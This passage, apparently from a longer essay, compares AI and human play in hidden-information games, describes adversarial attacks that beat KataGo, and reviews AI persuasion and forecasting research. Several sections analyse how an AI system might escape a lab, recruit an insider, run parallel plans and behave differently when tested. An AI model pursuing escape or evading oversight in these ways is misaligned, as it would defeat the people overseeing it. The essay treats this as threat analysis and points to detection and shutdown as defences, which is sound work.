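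The main test was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a Dutch four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. The team spread the games over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare, and paid him extra for each win or draw. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the games, adds that he was free to search for the program's weaknesses and knew it would keep the same strategy throughout. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

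It is also close to the situation in the minimax theorem, where one player fixes a mixed strategy and the other looks for the best reply. Niemeijer didn't find a good reply in 20 games, although he might have in hundreds.

Ataraxos then played demonstration games against people attending the 2025 Stratego World Championship, winning 38 and losing 2. The games were outside the tournament, and the opponents varied in strength. DeepNash, the Stratego program that DeepMind published in 2022, had trained on about 5.5 billion games at a cost of millions of dollars, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 championship.

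Players told the team that Ataraxos seemed uncannily lucky, with the right pieces in the right places and gambles that kept paying off. This may have reflected good judgement about probabilities, which can look like luck to an opponent. Ataraxos's pieces were hard to identify from how they moved, and it sometimes bluffed in ways that people consider too risky.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. This weakens the claim that people cannot use minimax strategies, because a computer can do the calculations for them. If the rules are known and people have a computer they can trust, the less intelligent side may be able to buy a decent approximation of a minimax strategy. The approximation would protect them only as far as it was accurate, and a more capable opponent might have a better one.

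### A faster game with more luck

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested an agent in Generals.io, a game where two players expand armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called a general. Each player sees only the squares they own and the ones next to them. Both can move simultaneously every half-second, which leaves people very little time to think, and neither knows what the other is about to do.

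The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors by playing only against itself, and its only feedback was whether it had won. It then played on the game's public ranking ladder for two months without further training. It came first in all ten weekly rankings that overlapped those months and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games (82.5 per cent).

The agent also beat the two highest-rated human players. Over a slightly longer period, it won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu. Mithraaaa won only about a quarter of the games, despite having more than 250 in which to find a weakness in an opponent that never changed.

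Some of this lead probably comes from speed. The agent needed about 32 milliseconds to choose a move on a laptop, while people had to do all their thinking in the half-second between moves.

The agent can also infer a good deal about what it can't see. Straka and colleagues found that one component of its network tends to focus on the area where the enemy general is. In self-play games, after the two armies had met but before the general was visible, the component focused most strongly on the correct block of nine squares 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess. One clue may be that no attack has come yet, because an enemy who had started nearby would already have arrived.

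### How the gaps compare with chess

The Elo formula also works in reverse. If a player's effective win rate is s, the implied rating gap is:

gap = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

An effective win rate of 85 per cent gives 400 × log10(0.85/0.15), or about 300 points. The table applies this formula to the results above, to a smaller version of Stratego called Barrage, and to Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for Fog of War chess. The last row instead uses Stockfish 14's estimated rating to calculate its expected score against the best human players.

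| Game | Human opponent | Program's wins, draws, losses | Effective win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Niemeijer | 15, 4, 1 | 85% | 300 |
| Stratego | People at the world championship | 38, 0, 2 | 95% | 510 |
| Barrage Stratego | Niemeijer | 31, 5, 14 | 67% | 120 |
| Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | 16, 0, 4 | 80% | 240 |
| Fog of War chess | Players of varied strength | 97, 0, 3 | 97% | 600 |
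| Generals.io | Mithraaaa | 189, 0, 67 | 74% | 180 |
| Generals.io | shimatetsu | 32, 0, 18 | 64% | 100 |
| Generals.io | All rated opponents, including a few bots | 946, 0, 201 | 82% | 270 |
| Ordinary chess | Best players | Estimated from ratings | 98% | 700 |

The programs lead the best human players by 100 to 300 points in games with hidden information and by about 700 in ordinary chess. The chess figure is rough, but Leela's score against Nakamura also suggests that the lead is larger in chess. Leela played at knight odds, meaning it started without one of its knights, and its score still implies a lead of about 340 points. That is more than any of the hidden-information programs leads the best human by on equal terms.

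The short matches leave a lot of uncertainty. Winning 16 games out of 20 is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent, or a rating gap of about 45 to nearly 490 points.

Luck probably explains part of the difference from chess. Sokota and colleagues note that strong Stratego play requires so much randomness that competent players beat top players more often than they would in chess. Fog of War chess has no dice, but Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a perfect equilibrium player must sometimes lose to one who moves at random. A player wins by capturing the king, and an early queen move can threaten it from a distance without the victim seeing the danger. The victim then loses unless they happen to block the line. Such losses are rare in practice, and Obscuro won 1,000 test games in a row against an opponent that moved at random.

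Barrage gives more direct evidence. Each side has 8 pieces instead of 40, the games are shorter, and players must take more risks. The team used the same methods for both versions, and Niemeijer was the opponent in both matches, but the program's lead over him fell from about 300 points to 120. However, he had already played 50 Barrage games against a simpler version of the program, which may have helped him.

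The programs may also be further from perfect play than chess engines, which have had decades of work. Sokota and colleagues expect that other network designs could play better with more computing power. Extra thinking time alone seems to bring diminishing returns. In Zhang and Sandholm's tests, doubling Obscuro's time from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second per move added about 45 Elo points, while doubling it from 8 to 16 seconds added about 16. The current gaps could therefore widen, but much more thinking time wouldn't necessarily produce many more wins.

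### One game, a series or a winning streak

How much an upset matters depends on what happens after it. The agent's record against Mithraaaa gives a win probability p of 189/256, or about 0.74, and a loss probability q of about 0.26. This example assumes that the games are independent.

To win a best-of-five series, the agent needs three wins before its third loss. It can win the first three games, lose one game along the way (in three possible orders), or lose two (in six):

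chance of winning the series = p³ × (1 + 3q + 6q²) ≈ 0.88

Winning five games in a row is much harder:

chance of five straight wins = p⁵ ≈ 0.22

So the same agent is a strong favourite to win the series but unlikely to manage the streak. In a best-of-21 series, its chance of winning would rise to about 99 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of winning five games in a row, it would need to win each game about 98 per cent of the time. That requires a rating gap of about 670 points, nearly as large as the estimated gap between Stockfish 14 and the best human chess players.

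A long war in which both sides can recover from defeats is something like the series. Luck evens out over many battles, so the side that makes better decisions usually wins if both started with similar resources. A war decided by one battle is more like a single game, in which a 74 per cent favourite loses about one time in four.

A secret attempt to take power looks more like the streak. Suppose an AI system has to copy itself out of a laboratory, get money, recruit helpers, acquire weapons and disable its opponents' defences, and that people will discover it and shut it down if any step fails. If each of the five steps works 74 per cent of the time, the whole plan works 22 per cent of the time. The system needs to be almost perfect at every step, and adding steps lowers its chances.

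Repeated attempts favour the system if it can fail and try again, because people then have to stop every attempt. If the system has only a 26 per cent chance of success each time, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78 per cent. AISafety.info suggests that an AI system could pursue several plans at once, which fits this pattern if one plan's failure doesn't expose the others. If it does, each extra plan gives people another chance to catch the system.

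The side that needs an unbroken run of successes could change during the conflict. While the system runs on a few computers that people control, one visible failure might end its attempt. Once it has copies that nobody can find, a failure may set it back very little, while people still have to win every time. Early detection and a reliable way to shut systems down therefore lower the chance that any single step succeeds and also mean that any failure could end the attempt.

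Real contests are not independent, so these percentages are only illustrations. Sokota and colleagues make this point about their own match, in which Niemeijer adapted as he played. In a war, the loser of a battle has fewer soldiers for the next one, which helps whoever wins first. But a failed attack warns the defender, so a second attempt may be harder.

Some losses also have nothing to do with skill or strategy. The Generals.io agent played 23 games against an older bot and lost only one, when its internet connection failed. Many more things could break in an operation in the physical world.

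### Practice that a real conflict would not supply

These programs learned from far more games than a person could play. Ataraxos completed 163 million training games on a simulator designed to process about 10 million board updates per second. At half an hour per game, a person playing without a break would need more than 9,000 years to match that. The Generals.io agent trained on about 40 billion turns, or more than 50 million games at the average length of 730 turns.

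The agent also trained on an exact simulation of the game. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded Generals.io games in their simulator, and every square matched the real game's software on every turn of every game. What the agent learned in training therefore held in the real game. Sokota and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to decision problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

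No such simulator exists for a war between people and an AI system. Armies have rehearsed with war games for centuries, and one of the first hidden-information versions of chess came from a game that the Prussian army used for training. But the designers of a war game have to guess how battles, governments and frightened populations behave. If the guesses are wrong, a program trained on millions of practice games will learn to win a war that differs from the real one. Designers preparing for the first war of this kind would also have no earlier examples to check their guesses against.

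The lack of human examples might matter less than it seems. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent both beat the best human players without studying any human games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a good approximation to minimax play is safe against any opponent, so a program that knows the rules doesn't need a model of its opponent. A system that starts far behind, like Leela playing at odds, has a harder task because it needs a good model of human mistakes.

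Parts of a conflict may also be easier to simulate than the whole. Zewe reports hopes that the methods behind Ataraxos could eventually help with military manoeuvres, business negotiations and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity seems the most promising of these because software can be copied exactly. An AI system could attack its own copy of a widely used program thousands of times before attacking a real target. It could not rehearse a government's response to discovering the attack in the same way.

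## Weaknesses that a weaker opponent can exploit

Pim Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, which never adapted to him, but he found none. Researchers gave a computer a similar task in the board game Go, with much more practice. It found a weakness in a program far stronger than any human, and the weakness was simple enough for people to exploit too.

A rating measures average strength, because it summarises results against the opponents a player happens to have met. Worst-case strength is how well the player does against whichever opponent is best suited to beating it. Game theorists measure this with exploitability:

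exploitability = the best average score any opponent could get against the player − the average score that perfect play guarantees

Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and each side plays black in half the games. Perfect play in Go then guarantees an average of at least 0.5. A player's exploitability is how far the best possible opponent's average against it exceeds 0.5. It ranges from 0, for a player that nobody can beat more than half the time, to 0.5, for a player that some opponent can beat every time. Nobody can calculate the exact figure for a game as large as Go, but any opponent that averages more than 0.5 against a player gives a lower bound on that player's exploitability.

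### How a novice program beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Like the chess engine Leela, it combines search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning.

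Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its inner workings. The attacker started with random moves, so it would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo and learned little. The team therefore trained it first against early, weak versions from KataGo's published training history, then against stronger ones.

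The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the team added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. The team then trained another attacker against the repaired version, and this one found a different flaw.

This second attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes it much stronger than the best humans. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least about 0.47, close to the maximum. Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, or 14 per cent of the computing that went into KataGo.

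The attacker is bad at Go. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server and ranked at about novice level, and a novice on the team also beat it. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and beginners beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. The Elo formula can't represent a cycle like this. If KataGo and the attacker had played only each other, the attacker's rating would be about 620 points higher than KataGo's.

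### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then encircles the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but it doesn't. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before it loses the whole ring.

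David Wu, KataGo's creator, offers a partial explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming* (2026). Rules of thumb can show whether a group with an ordinary shape is safe, but they fail for groups that loop back on themselves. Such loops are rare when KataGo plays itself, so the network applies to them what it learned from ordinary groups. Wu says people also find loops confusing at first but can usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

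More search helps KataGo surprisingly little. When it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. The increase from 4,096 positions to 10 million, about eleven doublings, cut the attacker's implied lead from 620 Elo points to about 160, a reduction of roughly 40 points per doubling. By the estimate on KataGo's project site, doubling the speed adds 150 to 250 points in games between KataGo's own networks, although with far less search. When Wang and colleagues let KataGo examine a billion continuations in each of five positions from games it had lost, it chose a losing move every time.

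Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, then the strongest program available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

Ordinary skill achieves much less against KataGo. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat it 2–1 in a match for a large prize, but he received a two-stone handicap. Nate Morse, a Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz, in *go lives*, that KataGo's special settings for handicap games had been turned down. Shin also benefited from studying KataGo. When it steered the second game into a very complicated corner fight, he had already memorised the right answers from it. Even so, Shin received two stones while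 Pelrine gave away nine, a difference of eleven. They played different versions of KataGo, but most of that difference must come from Pelrine knowing about the ring.

### Attempts at repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix a known flaw in Go AIs and trained new attackers against each fix.

KataGo's developers had already tried the simplest defense. From December 2022, they started a small fraction of its practice games from positions containing rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but new attackers, made by further training copies of old ones, found rings that KataGo still misjudged. One attacker also found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recovering.

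In each of the second method's nine rounds, the team trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had already faced in training, but the last attacker still beat it.

For the third, the team replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. If the old design had caused the flaw, the new one should have removed it. The new program played at about the level of top professionals but also lost to the ring attack.

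| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's computing, relative to the program's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
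| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Wang's team estimated 14 per cent for the attacker in the top row, and the 10 per cent shown there is a later estimate by Tseng and colleagues. The 467 per cent is so high because it includes all the training that the attacker inherited from its predecessor. The extra training needed to beat the transformer took less computing than training the transformer did.

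The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the arms-race version when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little computing. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. But there are many kinds of ring, and learning about one kind teaches the network too little about the others. A person would hardly notice the differences, and amateurs can defend against all of these attacks almost every time.

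The flaw is now much rarer but has not gone away. Wu said in March 2026 that KataGo correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because people have added many examples by hand. But he considers the underlying research problem unsolved, since the examples will always miss some unusual combination. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing the old design with a transformer loses significantly less often to the original attacker. KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026, which made it stronger, but Tseng's experiment gives little reason to expect that the switch alone removed the flaw.

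Go may also be an unusually bad case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Training methods designed to approach an equilibrium, like the one used to train Ataraxos, might leave fewer weaknesses than KataGo's self-play. But Go has simple rules, few legal moves and programs that are far better than people, all of which should have made the weaknesses easier to fix than they would be elsewhere.

### What it takes to find and use a flaw

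Every player of a game too complex to solve has weaknesses, so the weaker side's problem is finding one. People had used KataGo for about three years, and many professionals had studied its every move, but as far as Wang's team knew, nobody had exploited these flaws. Finding them required a program that could play an unlimited number of games against a copy of KataGo.

Once the flaw was known, using it was much easier. Pelrine needed only some game records, and people have since used rings to beat several other top programs without having a copy of them. The attacking program did worse when the team tried it on two of those programs without retraining, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. A person could adapt the idea to a new opponent, but the program's play was still fitted to KataGo's replies. All these Go programs probably learned in similar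 ways, so a flaw they share might not carry over to a system built differently.

KataGo also doesn't learn during or between games, so the same trick could work 14 times. When its developers retrained it, the attacker needed about 1,150 more processor-days to get back to winning even 47 per cent of games. The flaw also had to be big enough to decide a game. Pelrine had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the captured ring to give him the win, and a flaw that lost KataGo only three stones would have been no use to him.

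A company that builds an AI system has better access to it than Wang's team had to KataGo. It can inspect the network's inner workings, freeze a copy and put that copy through the same situation thousands of times. If the system later escaped, the copy would still share its flaws, at least at first, which would give people an advantage. The copy would gradually become a worse guide if the system kept learning or trained a successor, and people facing a system of unknown origin would have no copy to practise on.

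Practice is also less reliable against a system that conceals its aims, because the system might recognise a test and behave differently. People could then spend years studying weaknesses that it would not show in a real conflict. KataGo, by contrast, plays the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an opponent is probing it, but a system that people shut down after its first mistake cannot use what it learned. Exploiting a flaw once may therefore be enough for the weaker side to win, if the loss is final and people have found the flaw beforehand.

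### Human weaknesses and AI persuasion

People also have lasting flaws of judgement that nobody can train away. Leela succeeded at odds chess largely by learning which mistakes people tend to make. An AI system seeking power would probably benefit most from people's mistakes about whom to believe.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a November 2025 experiment in which chatbots argued against the policy positions of 6,157 participants. Of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, 0.187 on the study's scale (standard error 0.051), and Grok 4 had the smallest, 0.118 (standard error 0.030). Both effects are nearly four standard errors above zero, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two models could be. The researchers didn't include human persuaders for comparison because older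 models had already outperformed them in a previous experiment.

AI systems are therefore already superhuman at one kind of persuasion. This is still a long way from controlling people. The experiment measured the average change in opinion on one of two political issues. Someone can move a little towards a policy and still oppose it, and most people who change their minds about a policy don't act on it. Control would mean getting a particular person to do a particular thing, perhaps something that would badly harm them, as reliably as the attacker beat KataGo. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria, and notes that their measures, such as attitudes and intentions, may differ in how close they are to behaviour.

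People can also become warier, which KataGo can't do during a game. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot tried to talk people out of misconceptions. A strong warning that it was biased against their political side reduced the chatbot's effect by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40), and a milder warning by 23 per cent (9 to 35), so roughly three quarters of the effect remained. The warnings also had a drawback, because they made people more resistant to having their misconceptions corrected.

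Averages can mislead here, as ratings do in Go. A system that needs help from one person inside a company would look for the most persuadable employee. Suppose each person it approaches has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of agreeing. If it approaches 200 people, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But about 199 of them would refuse, and any of those could report it.

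## How far better thinking improves prediction

An AI system that could predict which of 200 employees would help it would need to approach only one, and could avoid anyone who would report it. Much of the power that people expect a superintelligence to have depends on predictions like this. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* even defines intelligence as a kind of prediction, the ability to learn from few observations which actions will best further one's goals. But more intelligence may not improve predictions much, and a side can sometimes win without predicting better.

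### Why there may be little room above people

Greater intelligence doesn't help with a task that people already do almost perfectly, such as playing tic-tac-toe. It also doesn't help when nobody can get the information needed to do better. A superintelligence asked today how a fair coin will land tomorrow would do no better than a child. A poor human record therefore doesn't by itself mean that a machine could do better.

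What can be predicted depends partly on equipment. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* notes that a coin toss is random to a person watching it, while a robot with a high-speed camera may be able to predict how the coin will land. The robot's advantage comes largely from the camera, a material resource, and better thinking with ordinary human eyesight would help much less.

### How quickly small errors grow

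The research project AI Impacts bases its case for ceilings on prediction mainly on chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by δ, the error after time t is about δ × e^(λt). Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon, T:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

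Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, huge improvements in measurement extend the forecast only slightly.

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days. Then λ is ln(2)/1.5, or about 0.46 per day. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately adds ln(1000)/0.46, or about 15 days of useful forecast, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings at 1.5 days each. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 15 days. A smarter forecaster could write better equations and get more out of the existing measurements, but couldn't recover details that no instrument recorded.

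Jeffrey Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, analyzed a pinball machine in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round disk. An error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. At that rate, launching the ball a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

Real weather may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. In the formula, a small enough initial error makes the horizon as long as anyone likes. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, later proposed that in some fluids the horizon stays finite however small the initial error is. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* quotes his description of such systems. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in the finest details grow fastest, and each improvement in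 measurement adds less time to the horizon than the one before. If the first halving of the error added 1.5 days, and each later halving added 80 per cent as much as the last, endless halvings would add only 7.5 days in total.

Chaos rules out only some predictions. It prevents us from forecasting whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next July, but we can still predict that July will be warmer than January. The same may be true of people. AI Impacts thinks some important part of the brain is probably sometimes chaotic from the atomic level up, though it concedes that this is hard to show. If so, some of a particular person's decisions would be unpredictable to any observer. An AI system might still predict that about one employee in 200 would agree to help it, and that prediction could be enough to act on.

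### Whether people are near the limit

Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, but replies that this doesn't show that humans are anywhere near them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos made planning impossible for a superintelligence, it would also make planning impossible for people, who plan successfully all the time. How much better a superintelligence could predict depends on how much predictable structure people have yet to find, and according to the essay there is no principled reason to assume that little is left. This is a good reply to the claim that chaos alone rules out better prediction, but it gives no reason to expect a lot of undiscovered structure in any particular field. The amount probably varies between fields.

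Sotala's review of research on expertise gives some idea of where better thinking might improve prediction. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very good at what they do, while intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers mostly don't. The psychologist James Shanteau traced much of the difference to feedback. Weather forecasters face the same task over and over and soon learn whether they were right.

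Political experts seem to have predicted much less well than was possible. Harford's (2026) *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. They couldn't all have been right. An AI system that practised on thousands of past events would get the feedback that those analysts lacked. But a task with poor feedback can be hard to tell from one that is unpredictable. Stockbrokers, for example, may do badly because rivals have already traded on every pattern they could have learned.

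Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay calls AI a normal technology, predict by contrast that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think forecasts of such events have a high "irreducible error", and that people are already close to that limit. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the passage in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026).

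A common way to score forecasts makes this idea precise. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the best available information puts the chance of an event at p, and a forecaster says q, the forecaster's average score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can remove the term p(1 − p). If p is 0.7, a perfect forecaster's score averages 0.21, and the score of someone who says 60 per cent averages 0.22. Although this difference is small, someone who knows that the chance is 70 per cent and can bet at odds that imply 60 makes an average profit of about 17 per cent of the stake. People could therefore be close to the limit by the usual measure and still lose steadily to a slightly better forecaster who makes many bets.

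Something like this has happened on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months. Much of the gain came from speed, because the system could look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week. The founder said it could not multiply its money by that much again, because it had already taken most of the easy profits and other people's AI systems were competing for the rest.

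### AI forecasters against the best people

The most careful comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs the FutureEval tournaments. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. It combined the professionals into one team and ten bots into another, using each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. It chose the ten bots by their results on the questions the professionals hadn't answered, to avoid picking bots that had merely been lucky on the questions used in the comparison.

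*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros in each round. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Round | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
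| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scale is logarithmic. If the Pros gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 60 per cent chance, a gap of 20 points means the bots gave it roughly 49 per cent, and a gap of 0.26 points means they gave it 59.8 per cent.

The bots went from clearly worse to level in about a year. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large by luck about 94 per cent of the time. One side could still have a modest lead, because the p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

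Individually, the Pros still did slightly better than the bots. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the Pros because the weaker bots lowered its score.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to people and machines, with about fifty questions a season. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by 20 August a bot was in the lead and AI agents held five of the top ten places. In September, AI systems finished first and second, which was the first win for an AI (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

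Luck matters a great deal in a single Cup of fifty questions, and the more bots enter, the more likely it is that one of them wins by luck. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July from a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*, though the company sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an obvious interest in disputing it.

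### What a tie says about the ceiling

A tie between people and machines could mean that both have reached the ceiling, or that machines are passing people on the way to something much better. The rapid progress since 2025 can't show which is true, because it all took place at or below the level of the best humans. Alexander expects the next year of results to give a good idea of the answer, and the next two years to be decisive.

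There are hints both that forecasts are already close to the limit of accuracy and that they could still improve. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, found that none of 527 forecasters, human or machine, demonstrably beat the market prices they were shown. We would expect this if those prices were close to the limit, although the Kalshi winnings suggest that some prices can be beaten. The two FutureEval teams, however, disagreed a fair amount. The margin of error in the spring results implies that their scores on individual questions typically differed by roughly 18 points, even though the differences nearly cancelled out. When two teams with the same public information give different probabilities, at most one of them has the best possible forecast. Each team therefore had some room to improve, though perhaps not much.

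A conflict would also require kinds of forecasts that these contests hardly test. Good Judgment points out that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. They are also about what will happen, while someone choosing a plan needs to know what will happen if they carry it out. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

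Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. A recession may follow an opposition party's victory because the economy was already failing and voters blamed the government. The forecast "if they win, expect a recession" would then be correct but useless for deciding how to vote. Causal forecasts are hard to check because nobody can rerun history. The institute is trying to address this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

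Forecasters are also less reliable on unprecedented events. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it has since done so. A war between people and an AI system would also be unprecedented. And unlike Tesla's delivery figures, the opponent could hide information, change plans on learning of a forecast, or choose at random, as in matching pennies.

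### Acting without a good forecast

Professional pinball players mostly keep the ball away from the disks. They catch it on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back, so the 12-bounce limit on prediction, though correct, has little effect on their scores. Heninger argues that chaos limits skill at pinball because a player who can't predict the ball can't plan around it. He describes the ramp strategy too, but sees it as a retreat to the predictable parts of the machine. A commenter on the pinball essay replies that this is what control usually looks like, and another quotes a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days.

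A player can also steer a chaotic system by correcting it often. In the weather example, errors double every 1.5 days, so they grow about a millionfold over 30 days but only 59 per cent over one day. Someone who could measure the system and correct its path every day would not need a 30-day forecast. Engineers control the turbulent plasma in a fusion reactor this way, using systems that are very fast but not especially sophisticated. Speed can therefore substitute for prediction, which favours machines.

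AI Impacts grants that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable, but says that a controller has to act on the same things that chaos amplifies, and faster than the errors grow. The timescale for that growth is the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, which is about two days in the weather example. Nobody knows what it would be for a government, and an AI system without regular access to the officials concerned couldn't make the corrections anyway. Unlike plasma, people can also notice that someone is steering them and deliberately push back or cut off contact.

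A simpler way to cope with uncertainty is to choose a plan that works whatever happens. Suppose an army faces a 50 per cent chance of rain. A fast attack succeeds 95 per cent of the time on dry ground and 20 per cent of the time in mud, for an average of 57.5 per cent. A slow attack succeeds 75 per cent of the time in any weather. With no forecast, the army should attack slowly. With a perfect forecast, it would attack fast on dry days and slowly on wet ones, and succeed 85 per cent of the time. The perfect forecast adds 10 percentage points, less than the 17.5 the army gains by choosing the slow attack over the fast one.

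An AI system could use such plans to get around limits on its foresight, but its opponents could too. Offline backups, for example, protect data against many kinds of computer attack, including some that nobody has thought of, so defenders don't have to predict which one is coming.

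## Contests with more than two players

A person who plays matching pennies by tossing a coin can expect to break even against a superintelligence. The minimax theorem, which guarantees this, covers only two players. With three or more, a careful player can lose to opponents who have agreed to work together, even if that player is the most capable in the game.

### Why the two-player guarantee disappears

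Suppose three players each secretly choose heads or tails. If all three match, no one pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays each of the others a penny. When everyone tosses a fair coin, each player loses two pennies a quarter of the time and gains one penny half the time, so all three break even on average.

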